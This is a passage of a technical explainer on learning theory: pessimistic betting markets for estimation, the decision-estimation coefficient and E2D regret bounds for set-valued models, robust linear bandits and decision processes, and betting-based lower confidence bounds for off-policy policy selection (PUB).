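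The inaccuracy bound doesn't depend on λ, even though a larger stake pulls the estimate further outside the true model's set. With λ = 0.1 and equal wealth, the estimate for the arm starts at about 0.656 instead of 0.6965. At that distance from the set, the pessimist loses half its wealth to the model's bettor within about 50 rounds, and the estimate moves back towards 0.7. If the estimate stayed at 0.656 for 10,000 rounds, its squared distances from the set would total about 11, more than the B of 5.3 for a single model with δ = 0.01. The proof for B uses only the wealth of the true model's bettor, so the bound holds no matter who loses that bettor's bets.

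### When the best stake is not known in advance

The formula for λ requires the number of rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues faced the same difficulty in a related problem. Their forecaster spreads its choice over N actions and sees what every action paid after each round. It multiplies each action's weight by 1 + ηx, where x is now that action's payoff and η is a fixed parameter. Its total reward falls short of any single action's by at most

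ln(N)/η + ηQ,

where Q is the sum of that action's squared payoffs. With two actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and Q replaced by T, their recommended η is the same as Appel and Kosoy's λ.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that when the number of rounds is unknown, a forecaster can restart with a longer horizon each time the current one runs out, or lower the parameter gradually. Either method raises the bound by only a constant factor. Appel and Kosoy also suggest restarting with a doubled horizon. If the market restarts with its original wealth shares each time, the first two terms of A grow by a factor of at most about 3.4.

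The version with Q also shows that the term Tλ is often larger than necessary, because the pessimist's bound can use the sum of x² in place of T. If the arm gives a reward of exactly 0.8 every time and the estimates are off by 0.1, each x² is 0.01, and over 10,000 rounds they add up to 100. The first two terms then total about 84 with the usual stake, and a stake of about 0.083 would reduce the total to about 17. But the agent can't know in advance how large the squares will be.

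*Second-order Quantile Methods for Experts and Combinatorial Games* (2015) avoids choosing a single parameter by spreading a prior over many values between 0 and 1/2. A market could do something similar with ten pessimistic bettors, whose stakes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/1,024. If together they hold half the starting wealth, each starts with one twentieth of the total. Each one's wealth can grow at most 20-fold, so for every stake on the list, the total excess over received rewards is at most

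ln(20)/λ + λ Σ x².

The best stake on the list gives the tightest limit, even if we don't know which stake that is. If the squares add up to 100, the limit is about 36, compared with 84 for a single pessimist with the usual stake. If the squares add up to the full 10,000, the limit is about 348, compared with 167. Using ten pessimists therefore tightens the limit when rewards are steady and estimates are already close, but loosens it when rewards vary as much as they can.

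### How much wealth the pessimist starts with

The stake is the fraction of its wealth that the pessimist risks for each unit of difference. The pessimist's starting share of wealth is a separate choice. A larger starting share strengthens its pull on the early estimates and leaves it less room to grow.

Suppose the pessimist starts with a share p, and the bettors for the |H| models divide the rest equally. The pessimist's wealth can then grow by a factor of at most 1/p, and a model's bettor starts with (1 − p)/|H|. Repeating the two proofs with these numbers gives

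A ≤ ln(1/p)/λ + Tλ + √(2T ln(1/δ))

and

B = ln(|H| / ((1 − p)δ)).

These bounds reduce to the earlier ones when p = 1/2. The best stake is now √(ln(1/p)/T), so a pessimist with more starting wealth should use a smaller stake. The results below are for 10,000 rounds, 100 models and δ = 0.01.

| Starting share p | Best stake | First two terms of A | Whole of A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 303 | 607 | 9.3 |
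| 0.5 | 0.0083 | 167 | 470 | 9.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.0032 | 65 | 368 | 11.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0010 | 20 | 324 | 13.8 |

Raising the share from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces A by almost a third and increases B by about 40%. B rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the models' starting wealth. The third term of A doesn't change, so raising the share beyond about 0.9 gains little. If the stake stayed at 0.0083, a share of 0.99 would reduce the sum of A's first two terms only to about 84, since Tλ alone is 83.

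A high share also makes the early estimates less accurate. With one model, a starting share of 0.99 and a stake of 0.001, the first estimate for the arm that pays 0.8 is about 0.66, compared with 0.6965 when the bettors start with equal wealth. The model's bettor has to win wealth from the pessimist before the estimate gets close to 0.7.

*Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) similarly uses unequal starting weights. Its algorithm follows the advice of several experts and gives one of them a starting weight of 1 − η, where η is the parameter in the weight update. The regret against that expert is then at most a small constant, however long the algorithm runs, but the bounds for the other experts become weaker. The pessimist can't get a constant bound this way because its wealth changes with every reward. The chosen expert's weight never changes, since every other expert is measured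 against it.

The uniform bettor must also start with some wealth, so the pessimist's starting share in Appel and Kosoy's scheme is slightly below one half. If the uniform bettor starts with 0.1%, taken from the pessimist, the bound of 470 rises by only about 0.24.

### Tasks with several steps

In a task with several steps, the reward for a whole episode may be much larger than 1, so the pessimist needs a smaller stake. For T episodes with K rewards each, all between 0 and 1, Appel and Kosoy use

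λ = 1/(K√T).

With 10 rewards per episode and 10,000 episodes, the stake is 0.001. Even if the estimate for an episode is 0 and the agent collects all 10 possible units, the pessimist loses only 1% of its wealth.

The market for such tasks has separate bettors for separate steps and situations, but only one pessimist. It makes a bet at every step. Suppose the estimate for an episode with a given policy is 6. The agent earns 0.5 at the first step and reaches a situation in which the estimate for the rest of the episode is 5. The first step has fallen short by 6 − 0.5 − 5 = 0.5, so the pessimist's bet on it gains 0.5λ. The next bet starts from the new estimate of 5. When the estimator adds up the bets at the end of the episode, all the intermediate estimates cancel. The pessimist's wealth changes by the factor

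1 + λ · (estimated total reward − received total reward),

which is the same rule as before, applied to the whole episode.

The total wealth is no longer exactly constant. A policy may choose its actions at random, and the estimator balances the bets at each step before it knows which action will come next. Wealth is therefore conserved only on average. Appel and Kosoy show that with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the total wealth grows by a factor of no more than 2/δ over all the episodes. This gives the pessimist more room to grow, and the optimism bound becomes

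A ≤ K√T · (ln(4/δ) + 1 + √(2 ln(2/δ))) + 4.

For the same 10,000 episodes with δ = 0.01, the bound is about 10,250, or slightly more than 1 unit per episode out of a possible 10. If total wealth were exactly constant, the bound would be 10 times the single-step bound, or about 4,700. The bound still grows only as the square root of the number of episodes, so the excess per episode shrinks towards zero.

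### Estimates that are too low

No bound like the optimism bound holds for underestimates. In the example with one model, the estimate stays near 0.7 while the arm's reward is 0.8, so after 10,000 rounds the estimates total about 1,000 less than the rewards. The shortfall grows for as long as the agent pulls the arm.

The pessimist loses nearly all its wealth in the process but still keeps the estimate low. A model's bettor doesn't pull on the estimate inside the model's own set, so even a pessimist with 0.01% of the wealth determines where in the set the estimate lies, provided no other bettor pulls on it there. For the same reason, lowering the pessimist's stake would only reduce the small distance by which the estimate falls below 0.7, not move it past 0.7 toward 0.8.

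The shortfall can make the agent choose a worse arm. If the true model implies that a second arm gives exactly 0.75, the agent prefers it to the arm it estimates at 0.7 and loses 0.05 in reward per round. Regret against the model doesn't include this loss, because the model guarantees no more than 0.75 from any arm.

Other bettors can raise the estimate. Suppose the list also contains a model that correctly implies an average of at least 0.78. An estimate of 0.7 is outside this model's set, so its bettor profits until the estimate is close to 0.78. A longer list of models can therefore reduce underestimation, though it also makes B slightly higher.

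Even the uniform bettor can have this effect. Consider an arm with an average reward of 0.8 whose only model guarantees 0.3. The pessimist first pulls the estimate down to 0.3. The uniform bettor bets on even odds, and since rewards come far more often than the estimate implies, its wealth grows by about 20% per round. If it starts with 0.1% of the wealth, it has enough influence after about a dozen rounds to raise the estimate above the bottom of the set. The estimate then approaches 0.5, which is still too low but well above the model's worst case.

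The estimates only have to be "not too optimistic", in Kosoy's words, so the optimism bound would also allow an estimate of 0.79 for the arm that pays 0.8. The estimator gives 0.7 in the example with one model because no bettor there pushes it higher.

The bound limits the total over all rounds, so underestimates can also make room for later overestimates. After 5,000 rounds of estimating 0.7 for the arm that pays 0.8, the pessimist typically holds about 0.7% of the wealth. If the estimates then became too high, its share would have to grow about 135-fold before it held all the wealth. Apart from luck, the excess over the next 5,000 rounds could reach about 630, compared with about 125 if the pessimist had still held half the wealth. The earlier shortfall of about 500 offsets the difference, so the total over all 10,000 rounds stays within the bound.

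## How the estimate is turned into a choice

The market gives the agent an estimate for every action. The agent can't always take the action with the highest estimate, because the bounds on the estimates cover only actions it is likely to take. If the estimate for an action is far too low, the agent may never try that action and so never learn that the estimate is wrong. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a rule under which the agent sometimes takes an action with a lower estimate to test a model.

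### Two parts of regret

In any round, the agent's regret against a true model M is the model's maximin value minus the expected reward of the agent's action. Appel and Kosoy split this difference at the estimate:

(max f_M − estimated reward) + (estimated reward − expected reward).

The decision gap is the part that contains the maximin value, and the estimation gap is the other part. Suppose the robot chooses the kitchen, where its true average reward is 0.85. The one-in-five model is true and has a maximin value of 0.81.

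| Estimate for the kitchen | Decision gap | Estimation gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 0.81 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 0.60 | 0.21 | −0.25 | −0.04 |

Once the robot has chosen the kitchen, the estimate no longer affects its regret. Lowering the estimate shrinks the estimation gap and widens the decision gap by the same amount. Splitting regret into these two gaps is still useful because different parts of the method control them.

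With the pessimistic bettor, the total estimation gap is very likely to stay below the optimism bound, A. The bettor also widens the decision gap, but the inaccuracy bound, B, limits how much. For actions the agent often takes, the estimates have to stay close to the true model's sets, and every distribution in those sets gives at least the worst-case value. So if the agent keeps taking the action that is best under the true model, the decision gap soon becomes small. But the agent doesn't know which model is true, and the best action depends on the model.

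### The decision-estimation coefficient

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures this difficulty for single-valued models. The agent chooses a probability for each action, and the worst model for that choice determines the agent's regret. A model counts for less if it disagrees with the estimate about actions the agent often takes, because the outcomes will soon show whether the model or the estimate is wrong. The agent therefore either has low regret or learns from the outcomes.

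*Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) replaced this gradual discount with a cutoff. The cutoff keeps only models whose average squared distance from the estimate is at most ε², where ε is called the radius. The agent can't easily distinguish these models from its estimate, so it needs low regret under all of them.

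Appel and Kosoy's version for set-valued models, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, is

dec = min over p of max over μ of Σ μ(M) · p(a) · [max f_M − estimated reward of a],

where the weights μ must satisfy

Σ μ(M) · p(a) · D²(estimate for a, M(a)) ≤ ε².

Both sums run over all models M and actions a. The agent chooses the action probabilities p. The weights μ(M) are nonnegative and sum to at most 1, and the maximum is taken over these weights, which gives the worst case for the agent. D is the Hellinger distance from the estimate to the model's set, so a vague model is at distance 0 from many estimates. The formula uses the estimated reward of each action because a set-valued model gives only a lower limit on that reward.

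Suppose a steady arm gives an average reward of 0.6 and an uncertain arm gives a reward of 1 or 0. A broad model allows any average for the uncertain arm, while a bold model implies an average of at least 0.8. Both models are right about the steady arm. The agent currently estimates the steady arm's average at 0.6 and the uncertain arm's at 0.5.

If the agent always took the steady arm, it would lose 0.2 per round whenever the bold model was true and never see anything that contradicted its estimates. If it takes the uncertain arm with probability p, the decision gap is 0.1p under the broad model and 0.2 + 0.1p under the bold one. The estimate lies inside the broad model's set, and its average squared distance from the bold model is about 0.051p.

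For 10,000 rounds, two models and δ = 0.01, B is about 6. Appel and Kosoy set ε² to B/T, which is about 0.0006 here. The table shows how the agent's choice of p affects the result.

| Chance of taking the uncertain arm | Largest weight on the bold model | Largest weighted decision gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.052 |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.031 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.055 |

The best choice is to take the uncertain arm in about 15% of rounds. If that arm's estimate stayed at 0.5, the total squared distance from the bold model would reach B after roughly 770 rounds, which would include about 117 pulls of the arm. If the bold model is true, the inaccuracy bound almost certainly rules this out, so the estimate must rise. If the bold model is false, the agent can discard it and return to the steady arm, having given up about 12 units of estimated reward.

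A strict cutoff would work badly here. Once the agent took the uncertain arm in slightly more than 1.2% of rounds, the bold model would be too far from the estimate to count, so the agent would have no reason to try the arm more often. At that rate, a wrong estimate could go undetected for nearly all 10,000 rounds, and if the bold model were true, the regret could approach 2,000. Appel and Kosoy chose weights because they could not prove a regret guarantee for models beyond the cutoff. With weights, a model at twice the permitted squared distance still gets half weight.

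The same coefficient can be written with a price on information:

dec = min over γ of [max(dec_γ, 0) + γε²],

where dec_γ is the lowest value the agent can achieve for the worst model's decision gap minus γ times its average squared distance. In the example, the best γ is about 25, which means that the agent gives up 25 units of reward for one unit of squared distance. For ordinary bandits with K arms and single-valued models, *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* found that the original coefficient is proportional to K/γ. Adding γε² and choosing the best γ gives a value proportional to ε√K. With ε = √(B/T), the total over T rounds is then of order √(KBT), so it grows as the square root of the number of rounds.

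### The E2D algorithm

Appel and Kosoy choose actions with a version of Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D), an algorithm from the same 2021 paper. Before the first round, the agent fixes T and δ, computes B and sets ε = √(B/T). It starts with every model on its list. In each round:

1. The market computes an estimate for every action.
2. The agent finds the action probabilities that minimize the largest weighted decision gap over the models still on the list.
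3. It draws an action from these probabilities and observes the outcome, and the market updates the bettors' wealth.
4. For each model, the agent adds up the average squared distances from all the estimates so far, and removes the model from the list if the total exceeds B.

A true model leaves the list with probability at most δ, by the definition of B. The market and the choice rule are separate, so the agent could use any estimator with proven optimism and inaccuracy bounds.

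### Why the regret is limited

Let dec now stand for the largest value the coefficient has for any estimate. Appel and Kosoy prove that the regret against every model on the original list is at most

2T · dec + A + 2Tδ.

The proof starts with any model M on the list and an environment in which M is true. The optimism bound and the inaccuracy bound each fail with probability at most δ. Regret can't exceed T, so these failures add at most 2Tδ to the expected regret. The rest of the proof assumes that both bounds hold, so the estimation gaps total at most A and M stays on the list throughout.

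That leaves the decision gaps. In round t, let gₜ be the average decision gap for M, and dₜ the average squared distance from the estimate to M's sets. Give M a weight of 1 if dₜ is at most ε², and a weight of ε²/dₜ otherwise. Give every other model a weight of 0. These weights meet the condition in the definition of the coefficient. The agent chose its probabilities to keep the weighted gap at or below dec for all such weights, so the weight of M times gₜ is at most dec. Dividing by the weight gives

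gₜ ≤ max(1, dₜ/ε²) · dec ≤ (1 + dₜ/ε²) · dec.

The distances dₜ total at most B, so over T rounds

Σ gₜ ≤ (T + B/ε²) · dec.

Since ε² = B/T, the bracket equals 2T, which completes the proof. The agent may have a large decision gap in rounds when the estimate is far from the true model, but B limits the number of such rounds.

The last two terms of the bound, A and 2Tδ, depend on δ. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, A is about 470 and 2Tδ is 200. Lowering δ to 0.0001 raises A to about 596 and reduces 2Tδ to 2, so their sum falls from about 670 to about 598. The smaller δ also raises B by about 4.6, which makes the radius larger.

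A grows as √T, so the bound grows at least that fast, however easy the problem is. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved that regret grows only logarithmically for some set-valued problems where the best option beats the alternatives by a fixed gap. Appel and Kosoy's general bound doesn't reproduce this result.

### Robust linear bandits

Kosoy's thesis also gives the first case where the new theory improves on an earlier bound. One of its examples is a small city with a road from a neighbourhood to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third that crosses both. The agent sets how long each traffic light stays green, aiming to keep waiting times low.

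Each model fixes the average traffic on the crossing road and the average total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. It leaves open how people divide their trips between the two, which may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. An ordinary bandit algorithm requires a fixed distribution for each setting of the lights. Algorithms for adversarial bandits allow the distribution to change, but with infinitely many settings they require the reward to vary regularly from one setting to the next. That may not hold here, because drivers may change their behavior abruptly.

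In this class of problems, called robust linear bandits, each model is a set of linear equations that the outcome probabilities must satisfy. Let Z be the dimension of the space of models and W the number of equations. Up to logarithms, Kosoy's earlier regret bound was

Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(WT),

where s measures the angle between a model's set and the edges of the space of distributions, and R resembles a condition number, a measure of how much small errors can grow. Appel and Kosoy replace Z² with Z and leave the rest unchanged.

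The improvement follows from the general bound. Leaving out s, R and logarithms, the coefficient is at most of order √(WZ) · ε, and B is of order Z. The term 2T · dec is therefore of order √(WZ) · √(ZT), which simplifies to Z√(WT). In ordinary linear bandits, the best possible regret also grows in proportion to the dimension. If Z is 10, the new bound is about a tenth of the old one, and the agent needs about a hundredth as many rounds to reach the same guaranteed regret per round.

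### Robust decision processes

In the other case, the task has several steps, and at each step the environment may choose the distribution of the reward and next state from a set. Researchers call this a robust Markov decision process. It is equivalent to a two-player game in which the agent never sees its opponent's moves.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, gave the first algorithm for such games whose regret against the maximin value grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They also proved the result that led Appel and Kosoy to reject the best policy in hindsight as a standard. In their construction, the opponent randomly rearranges the intermediate situations in every episode, so only the final reward gives information about a hidden sequence of H binary choices. When H is 20, there are about a million sequences to search.

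Let H be the number of steps, S the number of situations, m the number of actions and T the number of episodes. Up to logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's regret is of order

H · √(S³mT).

The first step in proving this bound is to replace the models with simpler ones. At each step and in each situation, a simpler model gives a lower limit on the average of one action's reward plus a score for the next situation, and does not constrain the other actions. Every model on the original list has a simpler counterpart that is true whenever the original is, and low regret against the counterpart implies low regret against the original. With a modified measure of distance, the coefficient is of order √(HSm) · ε and B is of order HS², which together give the bound.

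The bound of Tian and colleagues is of order H² · (Sm)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) once T is at least H³Sm. They allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, while Appel and Kosoy limit expected rewards to about 1 per episode. On the second scale, the earlier bound loses one factor of H. The new bound is then lower when

H · S^(3/2) · m^(1/2) · T^(1/2) < H · S^(1/3) · m^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

If we ignore constants and logarithms, solving for T gives T > S⁷m. The number of steps cancels out. With 10 situations, four actions and 10 steps, the two bounds on regret per episode compare as follows.

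| Episodes | Earlier bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 40 million | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 billion | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At 400,000 episodes the new bound is uninformative, since the agent can't lose much more than 1 per episode anyway. With 50 situations, the new bound would become lower than the earlier one only after about 3 trillion episodes. The exception is very long episodes: if H is larger than S², then H³Sm exceeds S⁷m, so the new bound is lower wherever this form of the earlier bound applies.

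### What the bounds leave open

The algorithm of Tian and colleagues also needs far less computation, since it only keeps a table with an entry for each step, situation and action. E2D has to solve a minimization over all policies and models in every episode. Appel and Kosoy do not address how to do this efficiently, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in robust decision processes. One earlier algorithm does, but it has to observe the opponent's actions, which for a robot would mean observing whatever determines how the people around it behave.

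Appel and Kosoy also don't know how close their regret is to the best possible. They prove a lower limit for every algorithm, but the gap between it and their upper limit is wide. The table shows how the two limits grow with T, leaving out logarithmic factors and the effect of estimation.

| How the coefficient shrinks | Regret of E2D at most | Regret of any algorithm at least |
|---|---|---|
| as ε | T^(1/2) | no result |
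| as ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| as ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

In the middle row, the best possible regret after a million rounds could be anywhere between about 1,000 and 32,000.

The limits are enough to determine whether a problem is learnable in Appel and Kosoy's sense, meaning that some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. No algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. E2D achieves it if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and A and B grow more slowly than T raised to some power below 1.

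For single-valued models, Foster and colleagues proved nearly matching lower and upper limits. Up to logarithms, both have the form T · dec, but the lower limit uses a radius of about √(1/T) and the upper limit uses one of about √(ln|H|/T), where |H| is the number of models. With a million models, the larger radius is 3.7 times the smaller. This difference comes from estimation, and they leave it unresolved.

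### Adding optimism to the estimate

Other researchers favour high estimated rewards, which the pessimistic bettor's term penalizes. In Thompson sampling, an older method, the agent draws one model at random according to its current beliefs and takes the action that is best under that model. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that this explores too little. Its version gives each model a bonus in every round, proportional to the highest reward available under that model, up to a cap.

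Suppose one arm has a known reward of 0.6. One model predicts a reward of 0.5 for a second arm and another predicts 0.8, and the agent gives the 0.8 model a weight of 1%. Under ordinary Thompson sampling, the agent tries the second arm in 1% of rounds. Adding a bonus of 0.1 times the highest reward each model predicts raises the odds of the 0.8 model by about 2% per round, so without new evidence the two models would have equal weight after about 230 rounds.

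If the second arm yields a reward of 0.5, each pull lowers the odds of the 0.8 model again. When the agent weighs models by their total squared prediction error, the 0.8 model's weight settles at around 22%, and the agent loses about 0.022 per round. A bonus a tenth as large would cut this loss to about 0.002, but the agent would take ten times as long to start considering a neglected model.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) combines this kind of estimation with E2D. It splits regret into two parts at the highest estimated reward of any action. The estimator has to keep this estimate from falling far below the true best value, and the choice rule limits how far it exceeds the reward of the action the agent takes. In Appel and Kosoy's method, the estimator instead prevents overestimates, and the choice rule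 compensates for underestimates.

Optimism suits single-valued models because when the agent acts on an overestimate, the rewards it receives reveal the error. With a set-valued model, an estimate can be too high and still lie inside a true model's set. For example, if an arm pays at least 0.7, an optimistic bonus would favour an estimate of 1, and the agent's measure of accuracy would not correct it.

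An agent can still be optimistic about which set-valued model is true, as long as it assumes the worst within each model. Kosoy built her algorithm for robust linear bandits on the upper-confidence-bound method. Tian and colleagues also use optimistic estimates of the maximin value, but choose actions with a rule designed for adversarial bandits. Against a weak opponent, their estimates may stay above the maximin value forever, because the rewards are higher than that value. Tian and colleagues give this as part of the reason their regret bound doesn't reach √T.

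Even for single-valued models, the benefit of optimistic estimation depends on how the agent measures error. Foster and colleagues proved that with the Hellinger distance, it can't improve the coefficient by more than constant factors and a small additive term. It can help a great deal when the agent estimates only the values of actions, as in Q-learning, and not the probabilities of what happens next. The natural measures of error are then asymmetric. In one example with two situations and two actions, the optimistic coefficient is of order H/γ, while the ordinary one can be of order 2^H/γ, capped at a constant. For H = 20 steps, the numerators are 20 and about a million.

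*Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) studies tasks in which the effects of actions follow fixed probabilities but the rewards may change arbitrarily. The agent learns about groups of models instead of single models. Larger groups are easier to tell apart by observation but make it harder to choose a good action. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) treats such tasks with a coefficient that improves on the optimistic coefficient. A set-valued model can also leave the effects of actions open, as the robot's model does with the cook. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents that use set-valued models with conventional agents.

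## Lower confidence bounds obtained by betting

The pessimistic bettor in Appel and Kosoy's market gains when rewards are low. Statisticians use the opposite kind of bettor, which gains when rewards are high, to compute lower confidence bounds. These bounds mostly serve agents with fixed data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such agents subtract a penalty from their estimates because they can't explore.

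### Testing a mean by betting against it

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed the method for rewards between 0 and 1. To test whether an arm's mean reward could be as low as m, a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and puts a fraction b of its wealth on high rewards in every round. After a reward of Y, its wealth changes by the factor

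1 − b + b · Y/m.

In effect, the bettor keeps part of its wealth as cash and spends the rest on shares that cost m and pay Y. If the true mean is m, a share pays back its price on average, so the bet is fair. If the true mean is higher, a bettor that chooses b well can expect its wealth to grow exponentially.

A bettor that makes only fair bets is unlikely to get rich. Suppose it starts with wealth 1 and stops as soon as its wealth reaches 20. Its wealth still averages 1 and is never negative, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. In general, the chance that its wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Jean Ville published this result, known as Ville's inequality, in 1939.

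The agent runs one bettor for each possible value of m and rejects every value whose bettor's wealth reaches 1/δ. The lowest remaining value is the lower confidence bound. If all the bettors use the same b, those with a lower m are always richer, so the bound can exceed the true mean only if the agent has rejected the true mean. The chance of that is at most δ, however many values the agent tests.

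For example, suppose 20 pulls of an arm have given 16 rewards of 1 and four of 0, with b = 1/2 and δ = 0.05. For m = 0.5, each reward of 1 multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.5 and each 0 halves it. The bettor ends with 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 41, which is above the threshold of 1/δ = 20, so the agent rejects 0.5. For m = 0.6, a reward of 1 multiplies the wealth by only 1.33, and the bettor ends with about 6.2, so the agent does not reject 0.6. The final wealth is 20 at about m = 0.535, which is the lower bound. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives a lower bound of 0.526.

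Ville's inequality covers all rounds at once, so the agent can check the bound after every pull and stop at any time. Hoeffding's bound holds only for a number of pulls chosen in advance. The betting bound also doesn't require independent rewards. It holds even if an opponent chooses a new reward distribution in every round, as long as the mean stays the same.

### Why steady rewards give tighter bounds

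If the arm had instead given exactly 0.8 in all 20 pulls, Hoeffding's bound would still be 0.526, because it depends only on the average and the number of pulls. The betting bound would rise to 0.605, because variation in the rewards slows the growth of the bettor's wealth. For example, a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves 75% of the starting wealth.

An approximation shows how much this matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards, g the difference between the true mean and m, and c = b/m the number of shares the bettor buys per unit of wealth. If g and c are small, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows by about

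c · g − c²σ²/2

per round. The best choice is c = g/σ², which gives a growth of g²/(2σ²). After n rounds, the bettor has therefore reached 1/δ if g is at least

σ · √(2 ln(1/δ) / n).

This is the margin of the betting bound. Hoeffding's one-sided margin is the same expression with σ = 1/2, the largest standard deviation that rewards between 0 and 1 can have. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, describe Hoeffding's interval as assuming the worst-case variance of 1/4. For an arm that gives a reward of 1 in 99% of pulls and 0 otherwise, σ is about 0.1, so after many pulls the betting margin is about a fifth of Hoeffding's.

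Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that with suitable bets, the betting interval is no wider than Hoeffding's once n reaches 40 ln(2/δ), which is 148 pulls for δ = 0.05. Shekhar and Ramdas prove a lower limit on the width of any valid interval, and the betting interval is within a factor of 2 of that limit, apart from a logarithmic term.

The agent doesn't know σ, so it can't compute the best b. It can instead use the universal portfolio, an investment strategy that Thomas Cover published in 1991. The strategy divides the starting wealth among all fractions b from 0 to 1 and lets each part grow separately, much like a market of pessimistic bettors with different stakes. After n rounds, its total wealth is at least the wealth from the best single fraction divided by √(π(n + 1)). The agent can therefore find the best fraction in hindsight, divide the wealth from that fraction by √(π(n + 1)), and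 still have a valid test. The table compares the resulting lower bounds for 20 pulls with an average reward of 0.8.

| Rewards | Hoeffding | Betting with b = 1/2 | Best b in hindsight, after the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 rewards of 1, four of 0 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 every time | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

With 20 pulls, the division reduces the wealth by a factor of about 8. When the rewards vary a lot, this loss outweighs the gain from the better choice of b. The division matters less with more data, because the factor grows only as √n while a successful bettor's wealth grows exponentially.

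### Judging a policy from another policy's data

Off-policy selection means choosing the best of several new policies using data that an old policy collected. Suppose a shop has randomly shown offer A to 90% of its visitors and offer B to the other 10%, and counts a sale as a reward of 1. The shop wants to know how much reward a policy that always shows B would earn.

The standard method multiplies each reward by an importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. Visits with offer A get a weight of 0, and those with offer B get 1/0.1 = 10. If B leads to a sale 30% of the time, the weighted reward is 10 in 3% of all visits and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.3, the correct value.

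The weights become very large if the old policy rarely took the actions that the new one favours. If the shop had shown B to only one visitor in 1,000, each sale under B would have a weight of 1,000. After 1,000 visits, the estimated value of always showing B would be 0 with a probability of 74%, and otherwise 1 or more. The estimate would still be correct on average, but a shop that compared many such policies and picked the one with the highest estimate would probably pick one whose estimate was high by chance, which is the optimizer's curse with much larger errors.

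Hoeffding's inequality is of little use here because its margin is proportional to the range of the rewards. In the first version of the example, with 1,000 visits and 30 sales under B, the range is 10 and Hoeffding's lower bound is below 0. A pessimistic bettor, which bets on low rewards, could go into debt. With a stake of 0.0083, it would lose more than eight times its wealth on a single weighted reward of 1,000. A bettor that bets on high rewards can't go into debt, because its worst result, a reward of 0, leaves it with 1 − b of its wealth. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) uses such bets to get a lower bound that doesn't require knowing the largest weight.

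To get an upper bound, Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, multiply the weight by 1 minus the reward, a product that is also never negative. Subtracting a lower bound on the mean of this product from 1 gives an upper bound on the policy's value.

### PUB

Selecting policies by their lower bounds was not new. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, had done it with a different kind of weighted average. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) had used betting, but without a proof of how tight the bounds were. Ryu and colleagues supplied such a proof for their method, PUB, which stands for "Pessimism via semi-Unbounded-coin-Betting". The version they tested works as follows:

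1. For each candidate policy, it computes the weighted reward of every round in the data.
2. For a possible value m, it finds the fraction b that would have made the bettor richest, and divides that wealth by √(π(n + 1)).
3. It searches for the m at which the result equals 1/δ. There is only one, because the wealth falls as m rises. This m is the policy's lower bound.
4. It selects the policy with the highest lower bound.

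In the shop with 30 sales under B, each with a weight of 10, the estimate is 0.30 and the lower bound is about 0.14 for δ = 0.05. If the data instead contain a single sale under B with a weight of 1,000, the estimate is 1 but the lower bound is only about 0.0003, because one sale could be luck and is very weak evidence whatever its weight.

The guarantee concerns regret against the best candidate. Let v be that policy's value, V the variance of its weighted reward, and K the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is at most the larger of

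√(48 · V · F / n) and 12 · v · F / n,

where F = ln(√(π(n + 1)) · K²/δ²). Suppose there are 100 candidates, a million visits and δ = 0.05, and that always showing B is the best policy. If the old policy showed B to 10% of visitors, V is 2.9 and the limit is about 0.056. If it showed B to one visitor in 1,000, V is about 300 and the limit is 0.57, which is uninformative because the best policy itself earns only 0.3.

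As with other pessimistic methods for fixed data, the limit depends on how uncertain the best policy's value is, and the other candidates affect it only through their number. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that account for risk as well as average reward.

Earlier guarantees of this kind depended on the average square of the weighted reward instead of its variance. If a policy's weighted reward averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average square is 0.65 but the variance is only 0.01. The earlier methods also had a parameter whose best value depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. PUB adapts to the data without tuning, but this requires including the logarithm of √(π(n + 1)) in F.

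### How PUB performed

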